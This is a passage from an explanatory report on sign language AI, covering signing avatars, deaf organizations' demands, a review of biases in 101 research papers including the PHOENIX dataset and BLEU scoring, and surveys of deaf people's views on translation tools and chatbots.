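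Several of the projects that De Meulder reviewed in 2021 promised that avatars would only fill in when no interpreter was available. She called this argument a red herring and predicted that avatars would replace live interpreters anyway. Deaf survey respondents have expressed similar fears. So far the evidence for replacement is mostly indirect, and the risk varies by setting. In a hospital that now books interpreters, an avatar could easily become the cheaper substitute, while on a website that has never offered signing, it would add signing where there was none. Promising not to replace interpreters means little unless deaf people can still insist on having one.

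### What British and European deaf organizations demand

In its discussion paper of April 2025, the British Deaf Association takes no position for or against AI that produces or understands BSL. It expects the technology to arrive whatever deaf people think of it, and says it could be a "tremendous step forwards" if companies and government departments use it to translate their websites. The association calls for a strong framework on quality and safety, developed under deaf leadership. It wants deaf people in leading professional roles at every stage, from design to evaluation, and wants developers to use recordings of signers only with the signers' informed consent.

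The association also raises questions that a linguistic test would miss, such as who is liable for a mistranslation and whether a system can handle regional dialects and the signing of ethnic minorities. A deaf participant in its discussions wondered whether an AI interpreter could answer a question. The association calls it a political choice that developers started with English-to-BSL translation, as if deaf people mainly needed messages from the hearing majority. It worries that government departments, the largest buyers of interpreting, could be sold AI that seems cheap but costs more in the long run. It also suggests that companies pay a percentage of turnover to projects that support BSL, since the language community supplies their raw material.

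The European Union of the Deaf, a federation of national associations, went further in a declaration of 11 principles. It appears in Venade (2025), in *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*. The sign language company Signly sponsored the project, although the demands would restrict any company in the field. Under the declaration:

- Deaf people must be free to choose among several good options, and nobody may impose AI on them in place of a professional interpreter, particularly in education, justice, health, political life and employment.
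- Deaf professionals must directly lead the development, testing and introduction of these systems.
- Viewers must know when signing is AI-generated, and must be able to complain in their national sign language.
- Developers must train their systems on recordings of deaf native signers who have given consent they can withdraw, and never on data from interpreters.

The last demand conflicts with current practice. Signapse builds its signers from extensive recordings of professional interpreters, according to a press release in National Law Review's *Real-Time Accessibility*, although it developed the BSL model with the Royal Association for Deaf People. The demand is also in tension with De Meulder's criticism of existing datasets. She agrees that interpreters are poor models but finds that many collections already favor native signers, who are often white and often went to residential schools.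 Since few deaf people learn to sign from their parents, a system trained only on people who signed from birth would learn from a small minority of its potential viewers. The declaration does require testing by deaf people who represent the diversity of their communities, which would help reveal the problem but not remove it from the data.

### How deaf and hearing signers rated avatars

The experiment by Quandt and colleagues shows how much a rating can depend on who gives it. They recruited ASL users online and analyzed ratings from 83 deaf, 34 hard-of-hearing and 67 hearing people. The hearing participants had started signing at about 17 on average, compared with about 6 for the deaf participants. Everyone watched the coded avatar, the motion-capture avatar and a human produce the same eight signs, including MILK, LIBRARY and WEDDING, and rated them on scales from 1 to 5.

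| Average rating, all participants | Human | Motion-capture avatar | Coded avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 4.62 | 3.79 | 2.62 |
| Natural | 4.62 | 3.46 | 2.17 |
| Attitude (comfort and trust) | 4.40 | 3.02 | 2.65 |
| Creepy | 1.46 | 2.54 | 3.61 |

Ratings differed much more by type of signer than by whether the participant was deaf or hearing. Averaged over all three signers, deaf participants gave 3.17 for attitude and 3.57 for ease of understanding, while hearing participants gave 3.44 and 3.86. These averages include the human signer as well as the avatars, and they may hide part of the disagreement. People who had learned ASL earlier tended to find the human easier to understand and the coded avatar harder, and these differences partly cancel out in an average.

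The clearest pattern was that the later people had learned ASL, the higher they rated the coded avatar on all four main measures, with moderate correlations between 0.33 and 0.39. A developer who tested this avatar mainly on hearing people who had learned to sign as adults would probably have overestimated how well it suited lifelong signers. The three groups did not differ significantly in their attitude toward the motion-capture avatar or in how natural they found its signing.

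The groups also gave similar answers about where avatars could help. On average, they favored avatars on websites and in public places, and were significantly less keen on using one as an interpreter in a face-to-face meeting. This matches the distinction WFD and WASLI had made, even though many of the respondents were hearing.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because companies have moved on to generated video of realistic people. It also used only single signs, so it couldn't show whether an avatar handled sentences, the use of space or grammatical facial expressions. It asked participants whether the signing was easy to understand but didn't test their comprehension, and the two can differ. In an earlier study that Quandt and colleagues describe, deaf young adults all preferred a human to an avatar to present mathematics problems, but solved the problems equally well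 with either.

### The developers' case

*Contrasting Technologists' and Activists' Positions on Signing Avatars* (Angelini, 2023) compared the promise of new, efficient solutions with the often lukewarm response of deaf people. Technologists had systematically underestimated the complexity of sign languages, and deaf communities had too little direct involvement in the work. The paper concluded that the two sides needed a more precise idea of where deaf people would accept avatars, rather than that avatars were useless.

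Developers can reasonably answer that most of daily life takes place without an interpreter. In April 2026, Sorenson Communications (2026), an American company that also sells human interpreting, presented two prototypes for use in shops, restaurants, airports and hotels. One translates a document or recorded video into ASL, signed by a humanlike avatar. The other translates ASL into English text, so that a signer and a non-signer can have a conversation. If the second prototype works reliably, it will weaken the 2018 objection that the technology works in only one direction. Sorenson also argues that captions often lose meaning for ASL users and that videos recorded by interpreters are expensive.

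Avatars also have practical advantages over recorded video. Operators can change the text without calling a signer back to the studio, and viewers can slow the signing down or repeat it. Quandt and colleagues suggested that avatars could spread emergency information quickly, a use that WFD and WASLI warned against. If a flood warning goes out at night and no interpreter is available, imperfect signing might help someone who struggles with written English, but it might also give them the wrong instruction with no way to notice the mistake. It would be best to prepare and check as many warnings as possible beforehand, as the railways do with announcements.

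Signapse's live product turns short English phrases into signing without human review. The company says that the result may contain grammatical errors and is "not suitable for formal, legal, or official use". On the same page, the company recommends the product for live broadcast overlays and digital signs in transport. Buyers could limit it to harmless messages, but the technology doesn't prevent them from using it for service changes or safety notices.

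Deaf people make up 30% of Signapse's team, according to Zero Project, and they head its BSL and ASL translation. The staff list in Signapse's *How it all started* marks which employees are deaf, and none of the five chief officers is marked. The company also has a Deaf Leadership Board with two members. Deaf staff therefore have real influence over the quality of the signing, but the list gives less reason to think they decide which products to build or which customers to serve.

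Signapse's *Introducing SignStream Chat* (2026) describes a chat tool, released in September 2026, that turns typed messages into signed videos. Users can rate each translation from one to five stars, write comments or send feedback on video. Video feedback suits signers because they can show what was wrong. The star ratings are less reliable because anyone who types a message can give them. A hearing receptionist who knows no BSL might give five stars to a video that arrived quickly and looked convincing, even if the deaf visitor it was meant for could not follow it.

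## What a review of 101 sign language AI papers found

Companies that build avatars or translation apps usually draw on published research, including its datasets, labels and ways of measuring success, so a mistaken assumption can enter a product long before any deaf person tries it. *Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (Desai, De Meulder and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 papers for such assumptions. All five authors are deaf or hard of hearing, including Julie Hochgesang, the Gallaudet linguist who had criticized sign-language gloves. They chose to work without hearing co-authors so that nobody had to be guarded about suggesting that hearing colleagues contribute to the bias.

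The review's argument is about the field as a whole. Even if every project followed good practice, researchers could still be spending most of their effort on problems that matter little to most deaf people.

### How the reviewers chose and coded the papers

The reviewers searched the computer science section of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication, and found 222 papers from January 2021 to November 2023 matching the term "sign language". They kept papers about models that take signing as input and excluded literature reviews, theses, studies purely of users and work on avatars. Two reviewers judged each abstract and a third settled disagreements, which left 137 papers. They then removed 26 papers from 2021 and 2022 that had never been formally published, and another 10 that turned out not to fit. About half of the final 101 were preprints from 2023.

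Two people coded each paper, again with a third to break ties. They recorded how the researchers justified the work, which datasets they used, what labels the model learned to produce, and whether that model built on an earlier one.

| What the reviewers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Papers justified mainly by communication barriers | 64 of 101 |
| Public datasets that don't state who the signers are | 12 of 43 |
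| Papers on continuous signing that used interpreter-only datasets | 41 of 60 |
| Papers that used glosses | 51 of 101 |
| Papers that used estimated body poses as input | 34 of 101 |
| Video or image models pre-trained only on material without sign language | 24 of 59 |

Anyone can check most of these counts against the papers. The first count depends more on judgment, and the reviewers don't report how often the coders agreed.

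The reviewers accepted that deaf people face communication barriers, but objected to how researchers described those barriers. Many researchers wrote as if all deaf people sign, although many deaf people never had the chance to learn. Others blamed the lack of a shared language, but a deaf and a hearing person often share a written language, and the barrier is that the deaf person can't hear speech. Some also cited loneliness and poor mental health, which makes a translation tool look like a rescue and overlooks the ways deaf people already manage among hearing people. Only a few papers studied sign languages for their own sake, for instance by predicting how closely a sign resembles what it means.

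About two-thirds of the papers on continuous signing used datasets in which all the signers were interpreters. Only three of the 43 datasets were like this, while 16 contained only deaf or hard-of-hearing signers. The three were established benchmarks, the shared tests on which researchers compare their models.

Many models also depended on software that wasn't designed for signing. A pose estimator finds the joints of a body in a video, and the translation model then works from their positions instead of the picture. The common estimators were trained on videos of actions and gestures, where handshapes are much coarser than in signing. One team recommended a reduced set of points with none for facial expression. Other researchers pre-trained their models, first training them on a larger body of other material. In earlier work, Desai had found that a model pre-trained on a collection of human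 action videos recognized single signs no better than chance. None of the 101 papers measured what biases pre-training had introduced.

Desai and colleagues attribute these patterns to the dominance of hearing researchers who don't sign. They did not count how many of the researchers were hearing or could sign, so their figures don't test this explanation. Convenience alone could produce much the same patterns, since a free dataset with published scores would appeal to any researcher. Desai and colleagues agree that convenience drives many of these choices, but they argue that people who know a sign language are more likely to notice what the convenient choice leaves out.

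### How an assumption travels: the PHOENIX weather forecasts

The best-known interpreter dataset is RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather 2014T, usually called PHOENIX. It shows how one assumption leads to the next.

If a researcher defines the problem as a barrier between deaf and hearing people, the obvious solution is a translator. To train one, engineers need signing matched with sentences in a spoken language, and television supplies both. From 2009 to 2011, a team at RWTH Aachen University in Germany recorded the public channel Phoenix, which showed an interpreter during its news and weather broadcasts. Forster, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) wrote in *RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather* that they made the collection for statistical pattern recognition, not linguistic research. The 2014T version draws on 386 broadcasts (Koller, 2017, *RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather 2014 T*). Its 8,257 sentences, signed by nine interpreters,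 are all about the weather.

The interpreters were hearing people who translated German speech live. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (Müller, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) points out that they sometimes left information out to keep up, and sometimes followed German grammar more closely than the grammar of German Sign Language. A model trained on these videos learns how hearing interpreters sign under time pressure.

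Deaf and hard-of-hearing native signers wrote the glosses, according to RWTH Aachen University's *The RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather Database of German Sign Language*. Deaf people therefore helped make PHOENIX, but their task was to label hearing people's signing with German words. Müller and colleagues call the glosses simplistic. The glosses mostly describe the hands, and the only other feature they cover is mouthing, the silent forming of spoken words with the lips. To produce the German text, the Aachen team ran the forecaster's speech through speech recognition software and corrected the result by hand.

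A model's score depends on how closely its output matches that German text. The standard measure, BLEU-4, counts how many of the model's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the reference sentence. If p1 to p4 are the matching shares and B is a penalty for output that is too short, then:

BLEU-4 = B × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Suppose the reference is "it will rain in the north tomorrow" and a model produces "it will rain in the south tomorrow". The shares are 6/7, 4/6, 3/5 and 2/4, there is no length penalty, and the score is about 64. Another model produces "tomorrow the north will get rain", which is correct but scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Researchers calculate BLEU over a whole test set, which makes such extreme scores less common, but a translation can still score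 higher by matching the reference's wording than by matching its meaning. Also, if the interpreter left out the wind, a model that translated her signing perfectly would lose points for not mentioning it.

Once a score exists, researchers compete to beat it. Koller's download page listed a first result of 18.13. Müller and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on gloss translation, including the one that reported this result. All 14 used PHOENIX, and 12 dealt only with German and German Sign Language. The reviewers judged further gains in gloss translation on this dataset scientifically "near meaningless". Yet *Advancing Text-to-GLOSS Neural Translation Using a Novel Hyper-parameter Optimization Technique* (2023) chose PHOENIX for its realism, its professional interpreters and its wide use, the last of which Müller and colleagues considered a weakness.

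Recent experiments show that a high score can be weak evidence that a model understands signing. Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, hid parts of the PHOENIX videos from six leading models. With both of the signer's hands masked, three of the models kept 80% or more of their BLEU-4 score. Arm movements and mouthing were still visible, so the models weren't only guessing. But with the face masked as well, the five models that don't use glosses still averaged 7.3 points, almost three times the gap between the best and worst of the six on the full videos. Weather forecasts are repetitive, so a model that has learned typical German forecasts can often match several words without understanding the signing.

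The scores also depend on familiar signers. PHOENIX's standard split puts the same nine interpreters in the training and test videos. In *Rethinking Sign Language Translation*, Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues (2025) retrained three models nine times each, each time leaving one interpreter out of the training data and testing on that person. One model's average score fell from 21.44 to 10.53 and another's from 15.74 to 10.24. The third, which had the best score on the standard test, fell from 22.74 to 4.18, the lowest of the three. Models that translate an unfamiliar hearing interpreter's forecasts this poorly are unlikely to work well for a deaf person signing about something else.

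### Why glosses matter so much

The hearing majority's influence on the data is clearest in the glosses, because they label signs with the majority's words, and signs with the same label are treated as the same sign. WLASL, a large collection of ASL videos, merges labels from several websites. It gives the label PRESENT to two different signs, one for a gift and one for the current time. It also has separate labels, DORM and DORMITORY, for a single ASL sign. A model may recognize that sign and still lose points for choosing the wrong English word. Desai and colleagues suspect that some reported improvements on such datasets come from correcting these labeling errors rather than from better sign recognition.

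Linguists, some of them deaf, also use glosses, but they design a set of glosses for a particular research question, and good practice is to keep each one linked to the video. *How Pragmatics Shape Articulation* (2025) explains that the link matters because a written gloss doesn't show what the sign looks like. AI researchers often drop the video and treat the glosses as the translation. Virtually none of the papers that Desai and colleagues reviewed described how the glosses were designed.

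Signers don't normally read or write glosses. Müller and colleagues give an example from Swiss German Sign Language, CHILDREN REJOICE WHY HOLIDAYS APPROACHING, which means "The children are happy because the holidays are approaching." A reader who doesn't sign could easily mistake the gloss for broken language, although the signed sentence is grammatical.

Fixed categories can also exclude signs that deaf contributors offer. Sem-Lex, a dataset of single ASL signs, recruited fluent deaf signers but discarded any sign missing from its predefined list. For another dataset, ASL Citizen, contributors copied a model signer's version instead of giving their own. Both methods make the labels cleaner. But ASL dictionaries have historically favored the signing of white people, so these methods might exclude signs from a Black contributor's own community. That contributor is in much the same position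 as an annotator who can only choose between two answers someone else wrote. Two of the reviewers had worked on ASL Citizen, and they include it in their criticism.

### Whose signing to use, and what counts as a translation

In its 2025 position statement *ASL and AI tools*, the linguistics department at Gallaudet, a university for deaf and hard-of-hearing students in Washington, D.C., advises developers, "Don't train AI models on new signers or hearing interpreters." Hochgesang and her colleague Miako Villanueva explain in the accompanying ASL video that much of the signing online comes from students who uploaded their homework and from interpreters at news briefings. The department also warns against copying an online dictionary or paying an interpreter to sign a list of prepared sentences. It wants developers to ask what uses deaf people see for a tool, what diverse groups of signers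 think of it, and which members of the research team are deaf signers.

Hochgesang helped write both the statement and the review, so the statement is not independent support for the review. The two also differ in emphasis. In the video, she says the data must come from people who grew up using the language, while the review warns against treating such people as the ideal signers, since many deaf people learn to sign late. The statement's written text is closer to the review because it calls for deaf signers who represent the diversity of signing communities.

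Even with better data, researchers would still have to decide what makes a translation good. Tang and Piper (2026), in *Reimagining Sign Language Technologies*, interviewed 13 deaf people in China who post signed videos for deaf and hearing audiences. One said that "literal translation between CSL [Chinese Sign Language] and Chinese is nearly impossible." In one video, a signer first translated "turning point", a phrase from pandemic news, with the signs for "turning" and "point". The signer then traced a falling and rising curve with one hand and pointed with the other to the bottom, where the change came. Another creator, who makes videos about mental health, signs simply so that her mother can follow, but writes more demanding captions for viewers who read Chinese well. Some creators add glosses, which one said were "mainly for non-signers to recognize signs."

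The creators disagreed about how to translate. One, a professional interpreter, rejected explaining depression through a story about someone who can't sleep, because insomnia is a different condition. Another explains China's Civil Code through stories about real people, since many deaf viewers find the formal version hard to follow. If a dataset contained only one of these approaches, a model that used the other would score badly, even though a deaf translator had good reasons for it.

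Tang and Piper conclude that developers should stop assuming a translation task has one correct output. A system might, for example, offer several translations and let people discuss and refine them. The evidence is limited because both researchers are hearing and don't sign, most of the creators were well educated, and the study didn't ask viewers which versions they understood. Translating a platform change also takes much less interpretation than translating an explanation of depression. Still, the interviews show that deaf people make decisions about audience and purpose that can't be assessed by comparing a translation with a single reference sentence.

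### How far the field's replies go

The most common defense is that data are scarce. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues describe a "data bottleneck" in which recordings of signing are expensive to collect and hard to annotate, while developers of text translation can use vast amounts of writing from the web. Television can supply more signing than a studio. A British dataset of BBC broadcasts contains 1,467 hours of interpreted signing, while How2Sign, an ASL dataset recorded in a studio, contains 79 hours from 11 signers.

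Researchers turned to television because data was scarce, but scarcity doesn't explain why the makers of 12 datasets didn't state who was signing, which would have taken almost no effort. Desai and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off between the amount of data and how well it represents deaf people, but they want deaf people to decide how to make it. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues largely agree. They recommend deaf principal investigators and warn that broadcast interpreting can teach models a form of signing influenced by speech. *Evaluation of Pose Estimation Systems for Sign Language Translation* (2026) lists the problems with PHOENIX's hearing interpreters but still tests its own systems on PHOENIX.

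The other reply is that newer models no longer need glosses. They learn to translate video directly into written sentences, as models in 18 of the 101 reviewed papers did and as Google's recent model does. Engineers had long known the weakness of glosses, which *Sign Language Transformers* (2020) called an information bottleneck. Cost was another strong reason to drop them. *SignRAG* (2026) says that expensive gloss annotation makes it hard to train on more data, and *SONAR-SLT* (2025) says that glosses are not standardized and take experts a long time to write.

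Dropping glosses answers one of the reviewers' objections, because the model no longer has to represent a signed sentence as a row of German or English words. But it still learns to produce sentences in a spoken language, often taken from subtitles, which may leave things out or present them in a different order from the signing. In television videos, the signer is usually still a hearing interpreter. Researchers still tend to score the result with BLEU, and *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation* (2025) points out that nobody had reported how well such automatic scores agree with human judgments of sign language translation.

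Gloss-free models haven't clearly become better at conveying meaning either. Ranum and colleagues had a language model write multiple-choice questions about each German reference sentence, then try to answer them from a system's translation alone. On PHOENIX, the five gloss-free systems performed about equally well, while the one system trained with glosses scored 9.3 points higher, a gap BLEU-4 had not shown. One system on one small dataset can't settle whether glosses help, and models trained on far more video may not need them. The new test improves on counting matching words, but they checked it against human rankings of text translation, not against deaf signers' judgments.

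Neither reply deals with the reviewers' first finding, that most researchers start from a communication barrier. A different starting point would lead to different tools. *Cripping AI* (2026), for instance, recommends prioritizing systems that help hearing people learn to sign or that benefit deaf communities directly. Desai and colleagues want deaf researchers to set the agenda and hearing researchers to support them. Adding a deaf collaborator to every project would not achieve this, because there are too few deaf researchers and teams often invite them only after making the main decisions. The reviewers also warn that deaf leadership could become a token gesture or favor people who are already influential, and they admit they don't yet know which deaf researchers should lead.

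## Surveys that asked deaf people what they want

Deaf researchers can set a better agenda if they know what other deaf people want, and a few colleagues can't speak for everyone. But researchers have run only a few surveys on sign language technology, mostly with a few dozen participants each. Many respondents wanted the technology only under certain conditions, which a yes-or-no question would have missed.

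### Who took part

Tran, Ladner and Bragg (2023), in *U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation*, surveyed 32 deaf people about software that would translate in both directions between a sign language and a spoken one. They recruited through email lists and social media, offered a gift-card raffle, and presented every question in written English and in an ASL video. They checked that participants knew ASL by having them read ten handshapes and identify three signs. Of the 32 participants, 26 gave themselves the top score for ASL, so we can learn little from the results about deaf people who sign less fluently or not at all.

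Bragg also worked on the global survey by Atwell and colleagues, which ran from June 2024 to May 2025. The team contacted more than 120 people and organizations in 35 countries, posted in 39 Facebook groups for deaf communities, and handed out flyers at a university that specializes in deaf education. It promised the World Federation of the Deaf $5 for each of the first 1,000 completed surveys, but received only 42. Twenty-one respondents were deaf, 12 were hard of hearing and nine were hearing. The team wanted deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents but kept the hearing people's answers for comparison. The questionnaire was a written form in ten languages, with no signed version.

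*Deaf-Safe AI* (2024), by the Advisory Group on AI and Sign Language Interpreting, an American consortium, is based on three webinars that the group held in fall 2023. Deaf people discussed automated interpreting at the webinars, and the group sorted their comments into themes. The group called the result a survey in a press release, *Sign Language Interpreting Leaders Chart a Path for Ethical AI*. But Star Grieser, a member, said the group had not had time to develop its own survey in ASL, according to a conference panel transcript, 3Play Media's *Advocating for #DeafSafeAI Regulations* (2024).

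Jeff Shaul, a deaf member of the group, warned the same audience that the webinars did not represent all deaf people. He added that points everyone agreed on may have been discussed too little to show up as themes. The group's leaders also had a stake in the subject, because they came from two interpreting organizations, the Registry of Interpreters for the Deaf and the Conference of Interpreter Trainers, whose members could lose work to automated interpreting.

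### Support and its conditions

Atwell and colleagues asked respondents to weigh the possible benefits and harms and decide whether people should develop sign language technologies. Their published percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Group | Yes | No | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| Hard of hearing | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 8 | 1 | 0 |

In total, 29 of the 42 respondents said yes. The hearing respondents were the most enthusiastic, and none of them chose "Other". A third of the deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents chose "Other", and some used the space to set conditions.

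Yet 17 of the 21 deaf respondents (81%) were concerned about hearing people making money from the technology, and 15 (71%) were concerned that few deaf people lead the work or contribute to it. Only three of the nine hearing respondents shared the concern about money. Thirteen of the deaf respondents favored development, so at least nine of them also worried about hearing people profiting from it. These views are consistent, because someone can want a tool to exist and still object to who controls it and who gets paid for it.

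One deaf researcher who had felt pushed out of the field was still undecided, but would say yes "if Deaf researchers are involved at each step". Another respondent rejected technologies made without deaf people but would probably accept deaf-led ones.

The US survey shows the same overlap. Of Tran and colleagues' 32 participants, 29 thought automatic translation could make services available in more places or at short notice, and 29 worried about hearing people profiting from ASL, so at least 26 held both views.

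A yes in the global survey can also overstate support for translation systems. Three deaf respondents saw no benefits in sign language technology, but only one opposed developing it. The questionnaire's definition of the technology included dictionaries, video editing tools for signers and programs that give students feedback on their signing, as well as translation systems. Someone who wanted a better dictionary but would never trust a signing avatar could have answered yes.

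Some of the disagreement seems to depend on whether people can get an interpreter. Respondents with little access to translation services were more optimistic about the technology, according to Northeastern University's *Survey finds skepticism of sign language tech among Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing community* (2026). One complained that interpreters were often unavailable and charged exorbitant fees. Another said the technology gives deaf people independence when there is no interpreter. But many respondents feared that organizations would use it as a cheap substitute for interpreters.

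Atwell and colleagues also concluded that people who see deafness as a cultural identity are more skeptical of the technology than people who see it at least partly as a disability, but their numbers are mixed. Four of the 13 respondents who chose only cultural identity said their experiences had made them more positive about the technology, compared with 12 of the 26 who chose both identity and disability. But ten of the 13 supported development and none opposed it, while 16 of the 26 supported it and two opposed it. Support was unanimous among people who saw deafness only as a disability, though this group apparently had only two respondents.

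Participants in the Advisory Group's webinars wanted each deaf person to be free to use or refuse a system, and they also wanted the community to have some control. In *Presentation to the Language Access Advisory Board*, a talk to a public body in Colorado, Shaul (2024) said that organizations such as the National Association of the Deaf should be able to influence officials who are deciding whether to adopt a technology. Individual choice and community control could conflict, for instance if a deaf person wanted an automated service that the association had advised against.

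Webinar participants also asked whether society was ready for automated interpreting. Like deaf organizations in their formal demands, they asked who would be liable for a mistake and whether deaf people would have somewhere to complain. They also worried that a system might support only one version of a sign and discourage regional ones. Shaul gave the example of a sign that means PORTLAND in Maine but that signers elsewhere read as PURPLE.

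### Which uses people accepted

Tran and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to use automatic translation in different situations. Participants rated going into a business highest, followed by self-service kiosks and informal educational activities. They rated mental health care, education settings and formal personal events lowest. Every participant showed some willingness in at least four situations, and 25 of the 32 gave the top rating at least once.

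For medical appointments, most participants chose either the lowest or the highest rating, so an average would describe hardly anyone. Medical appointments were also where participants had most often been unable to get an interpreter they wanted, although the law requires interpreting there. They expected more from the technology in a medical setting than anywhere else, rating the importance of accuracy at 4.9 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for kiosks.

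Participants may have split because they had different alternatives in mind. A patient has good reason to accept a machine, especially in an emergency, if the alternative is no interpreter, and good reason to refuse it if the alternative is a human interpreter. The question included neither situation, and asking about each separately would have shown whether this explained the disagreement. Participants also had to imagine how good the future system would be. They were told only that current technology did not work well enough for real-world use and might improve.

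Rachel Berman-Kobylarz, a deaf lecturer at Northeastern University who was not involved in the global survey, uses automatic captions for everyday conversations but wants human interpreters in medical and legal settings. She said she was "cautiously optimistic" about sign language technology and would support only deaf-led companies.

Shaul doubts that anyone can neatly rank situations from low to high risk. He told the Colorado board that an ordinary exchange can become dangerous if an automated interpreter fails to convey that he has a peanut allergy. His warning applies to restaurants and shops, where Tran and colleagues' participants were most willing to use the technology.

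Of the 32 participants in the US survey, 29 said they would be comfortable with a phone app, 22 with a stand-alone system such as a computer on a shop counter, and only six with signing gloves. Sixteen were interested in a wristband or smartwatch. When asked how an avatar should look, 25 chose a realistic human, while three said they did not want a signing avatar at all.

### How the questions shaped the answers

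A written survey is likely to miss deaf people who find reading difficult, and they may have the most to gain from signed information. In each group in the global survey, between 30% and 50% of people counted less need to read, write or type as a benefit. The share might have been higher in a signed survey, which could have reached more people who would value this.

To reduce the problem, Atwell and colleagues used ChatGPT to translate the questions and had native speakers check the results. After early feedback, they simplified the consent form for people who were less comfortable with written language. They also offered to try to arrange interpretation on request, but someone who couldn't follow the written invitation might never have learned of the offer. They acknowledged that the written forms may have affected how well people understood the questions. They read answers in languages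 other than English through Google Translate, which may have lost some of the meaning.

Other organizations have also left the signed version for later. The Interpreting SAFE-AI Task Force (2023), which worked with the Advisory Group, offered a survey for interpreter users in ten spoken languages and said that ASL would follow soon. Tran and colleagues provided ASL from the start, but participants still had to type their open-ended answers.

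The answers offered to respondents also mattered. Tran and colleagues' US survey listed 41 possible concerns under eight topics. Atwell and colleagues drew on that research but listed only five concerns: hearing people making money, system performance, few deaf people leading or contributing, accessibility, and legal and political concerns. Respondents could also choose "No concerns" or write in something else. The shorter list left out data privacy and employment, although 29 of the 32 people in the US survey had at least one concern about data privacy and 26 were worried about employment.

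The list also had no specific item for missing ASL grammar, which had tied for first place in the US survey. It offered only "system performance issues", such as a system working worse for some users than for others. When respondents described their experiences in their own words, though, their most common worry was accuracy, which 12 of them raised. Money and leadership therefore ranked first among the five listed concerns, but not necessarily among all of the respondents' concerns. According to Northeastern University, US respondents were especially worried about privacy, even though it wasn't on the list.

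A longer list would not have solved everything. The US survey took about 45 minutes, which probably put some people off. Ticking a box is also easy, so participants may have ticked worries, among the 41 suggested, that they would never have raised themselves.

Using American research to write the list caused another problem. One of the five options mentioned weaker legal protection for other accommodations, which means little to a deaf person in a country that never guaranteed an interpreter. The global survey can't show how well the list worked elsewhere, because too few people answered from outside North America. The team split each person who had lived on several continents between those continents, which gave North America about 15 of the 33 deaf and hard-of-hearing respondents, Asia between two and three, and South America none.

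Four hearing researchers ran the global survey, as they state in the paper. This could have affected which questions they thought to ask and how they interpreted the answers. They had worked with deaf colleagues before and consulted papers by deaf researchers, but they don't mention any deaf researcher helping to write this questionnaire or checking their interpretation of the responses. Some deaf people may have ignored the survey because hearing researchers were running it. Those who responded seem to have felt free to criticize, since most objected to hearing people profiting.

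These results are imprecise because only 21 deaf people responded, all of them volunteers whom the team recruited largely online. Even if they had been a random sample, the true figure for the 81% who worried about hearing people making money could be anywhere from about 60% to 92%. For the 71% who were concerned about deaf leadership, the range would be about 50% to 86%. The survey therefore can't establish which concern is more common.

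*Cripping AI* cites a much larger survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China, which found that fewer than 10% could fully understand the sign language interpreting on television. This is strong evidence of a problem with an existing service, but it doesn't show what the viewers would want instead.

The US survey report is also inconsistent about whether people who know about the technology worry less about it. Tran and colleagues wrote that participants who already knew of automatic translation had fewer concerns, and suggested that education might help reduce them. But in the averages they printed, people who knew of it had more concerns (32.67) than everyone else (26.64). Either the text or the labels must be wrong, so developers can't use this result to argue that deaf people object because they don't understand the technology.

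### What deaf people found missing in chatbots

People can judge a tool they already use more easily than one they have to imagine. *We do use it, but not how hearing people think* (Huffman, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 80 deaf and hard-of-hearing people in the United States about text chatbots such as ChatGPT. The published version also reports nine interviews, while an earlier preprint reported 11, two of them with survey respondents.

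A deaf researcher led the design of the questions. The team provided everything in ASL and English and avoided technical terms. Participants could answer open questions by uploading a video in ASL, so the survey was open to signers who would have struggled to type a detailed response. One person preferred a video call with a deaf researcher, who translated the answers into English.

More than two-thirds of the participants used a chatbot at least several times a week, and only 12 had never used one. Those who did used it to correct their grammar, adjust the tone of emails, simplify difficult texts and summarize meetings. One preferred it to a tutor because being corrected by it wasn't embarrassing. Another used it to sound more polite when raising access problems with coworkers and supervisors.

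Of the 68 people who had used a chatbot, 37% said they felt anxious at least several times a week when writing to hearing people without its help, compared with 16% when writing with it. Participants described their own experiences rather than taking part in a before-and-after test, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Some who already wrote English confidently felt less comfortable with the chatbot, and several complained that its writing sounded unnatural or removed their personality.

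The most common difficulty, reported by 44% of users, was asking the chatbot for what they wanted. Most participants used ASL as their main language but had to write their requests in English. Many wanted to sign to the chatbot instead. One suggested that it offer an ASL video explaining why it had changed a sentence, so the user could learn from the correction. Participants also asked for instructions written for deaf people.

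Others thought the chatbots had too little information about deaf life. One said the chatbots could not distinguish people who embrace a deaf identity from people who see deafness as a loss, and that their standard for professional writing came from "white hearing culture". Another asked two chatbots about the word "dumb". ChatGPT explained its older meaning, "unable to speak", and its place in deaf history, but Microsoft's Copilot did not. Participants wanted developers to train the models on writing by deaf people. Half of the 12 people who had never used a chatbot said they didn't trust chatbots, and a third had privacy concerns.

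One participant suggested that chatbots could reply in ASL word order, and Huffman and colleagues proposed training a model to accept and produce glosses until signing works well enough. This would help deaf people who find gloss easier to read than standard English, and so differs from the use that deaf reviewers of AI research had criticized.

The study's questions also encouraged participants to think about English. One section of the survey dealt with improving their English, and the interviewers asked them to use ChatGPT to write emails to a professor, a recruiter and a teammate who was often late. Even so, participants repeatedly asked for ASL, and they particularly wanted the chatbot to understand their signing. They found it tiring to translate their thoughts into English before asking for help, and they would still have to do this if an avatar turned the chatbot's replies into ASL.

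## The text telephone and video interpreting

Most people who answered surveys about automatic translation had to imagine the technology, but deaf Americans have decades of experience with two other technologies, the text telephone and video interpreting. A text telephone, or TTY, is a machine for typing back and forth over an ordinary phone line. Video interpreting puts a human interpreter on a screen. Many deaf people choose it for phone calls but object to it in hospitals.

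### A telephone that deaf people built

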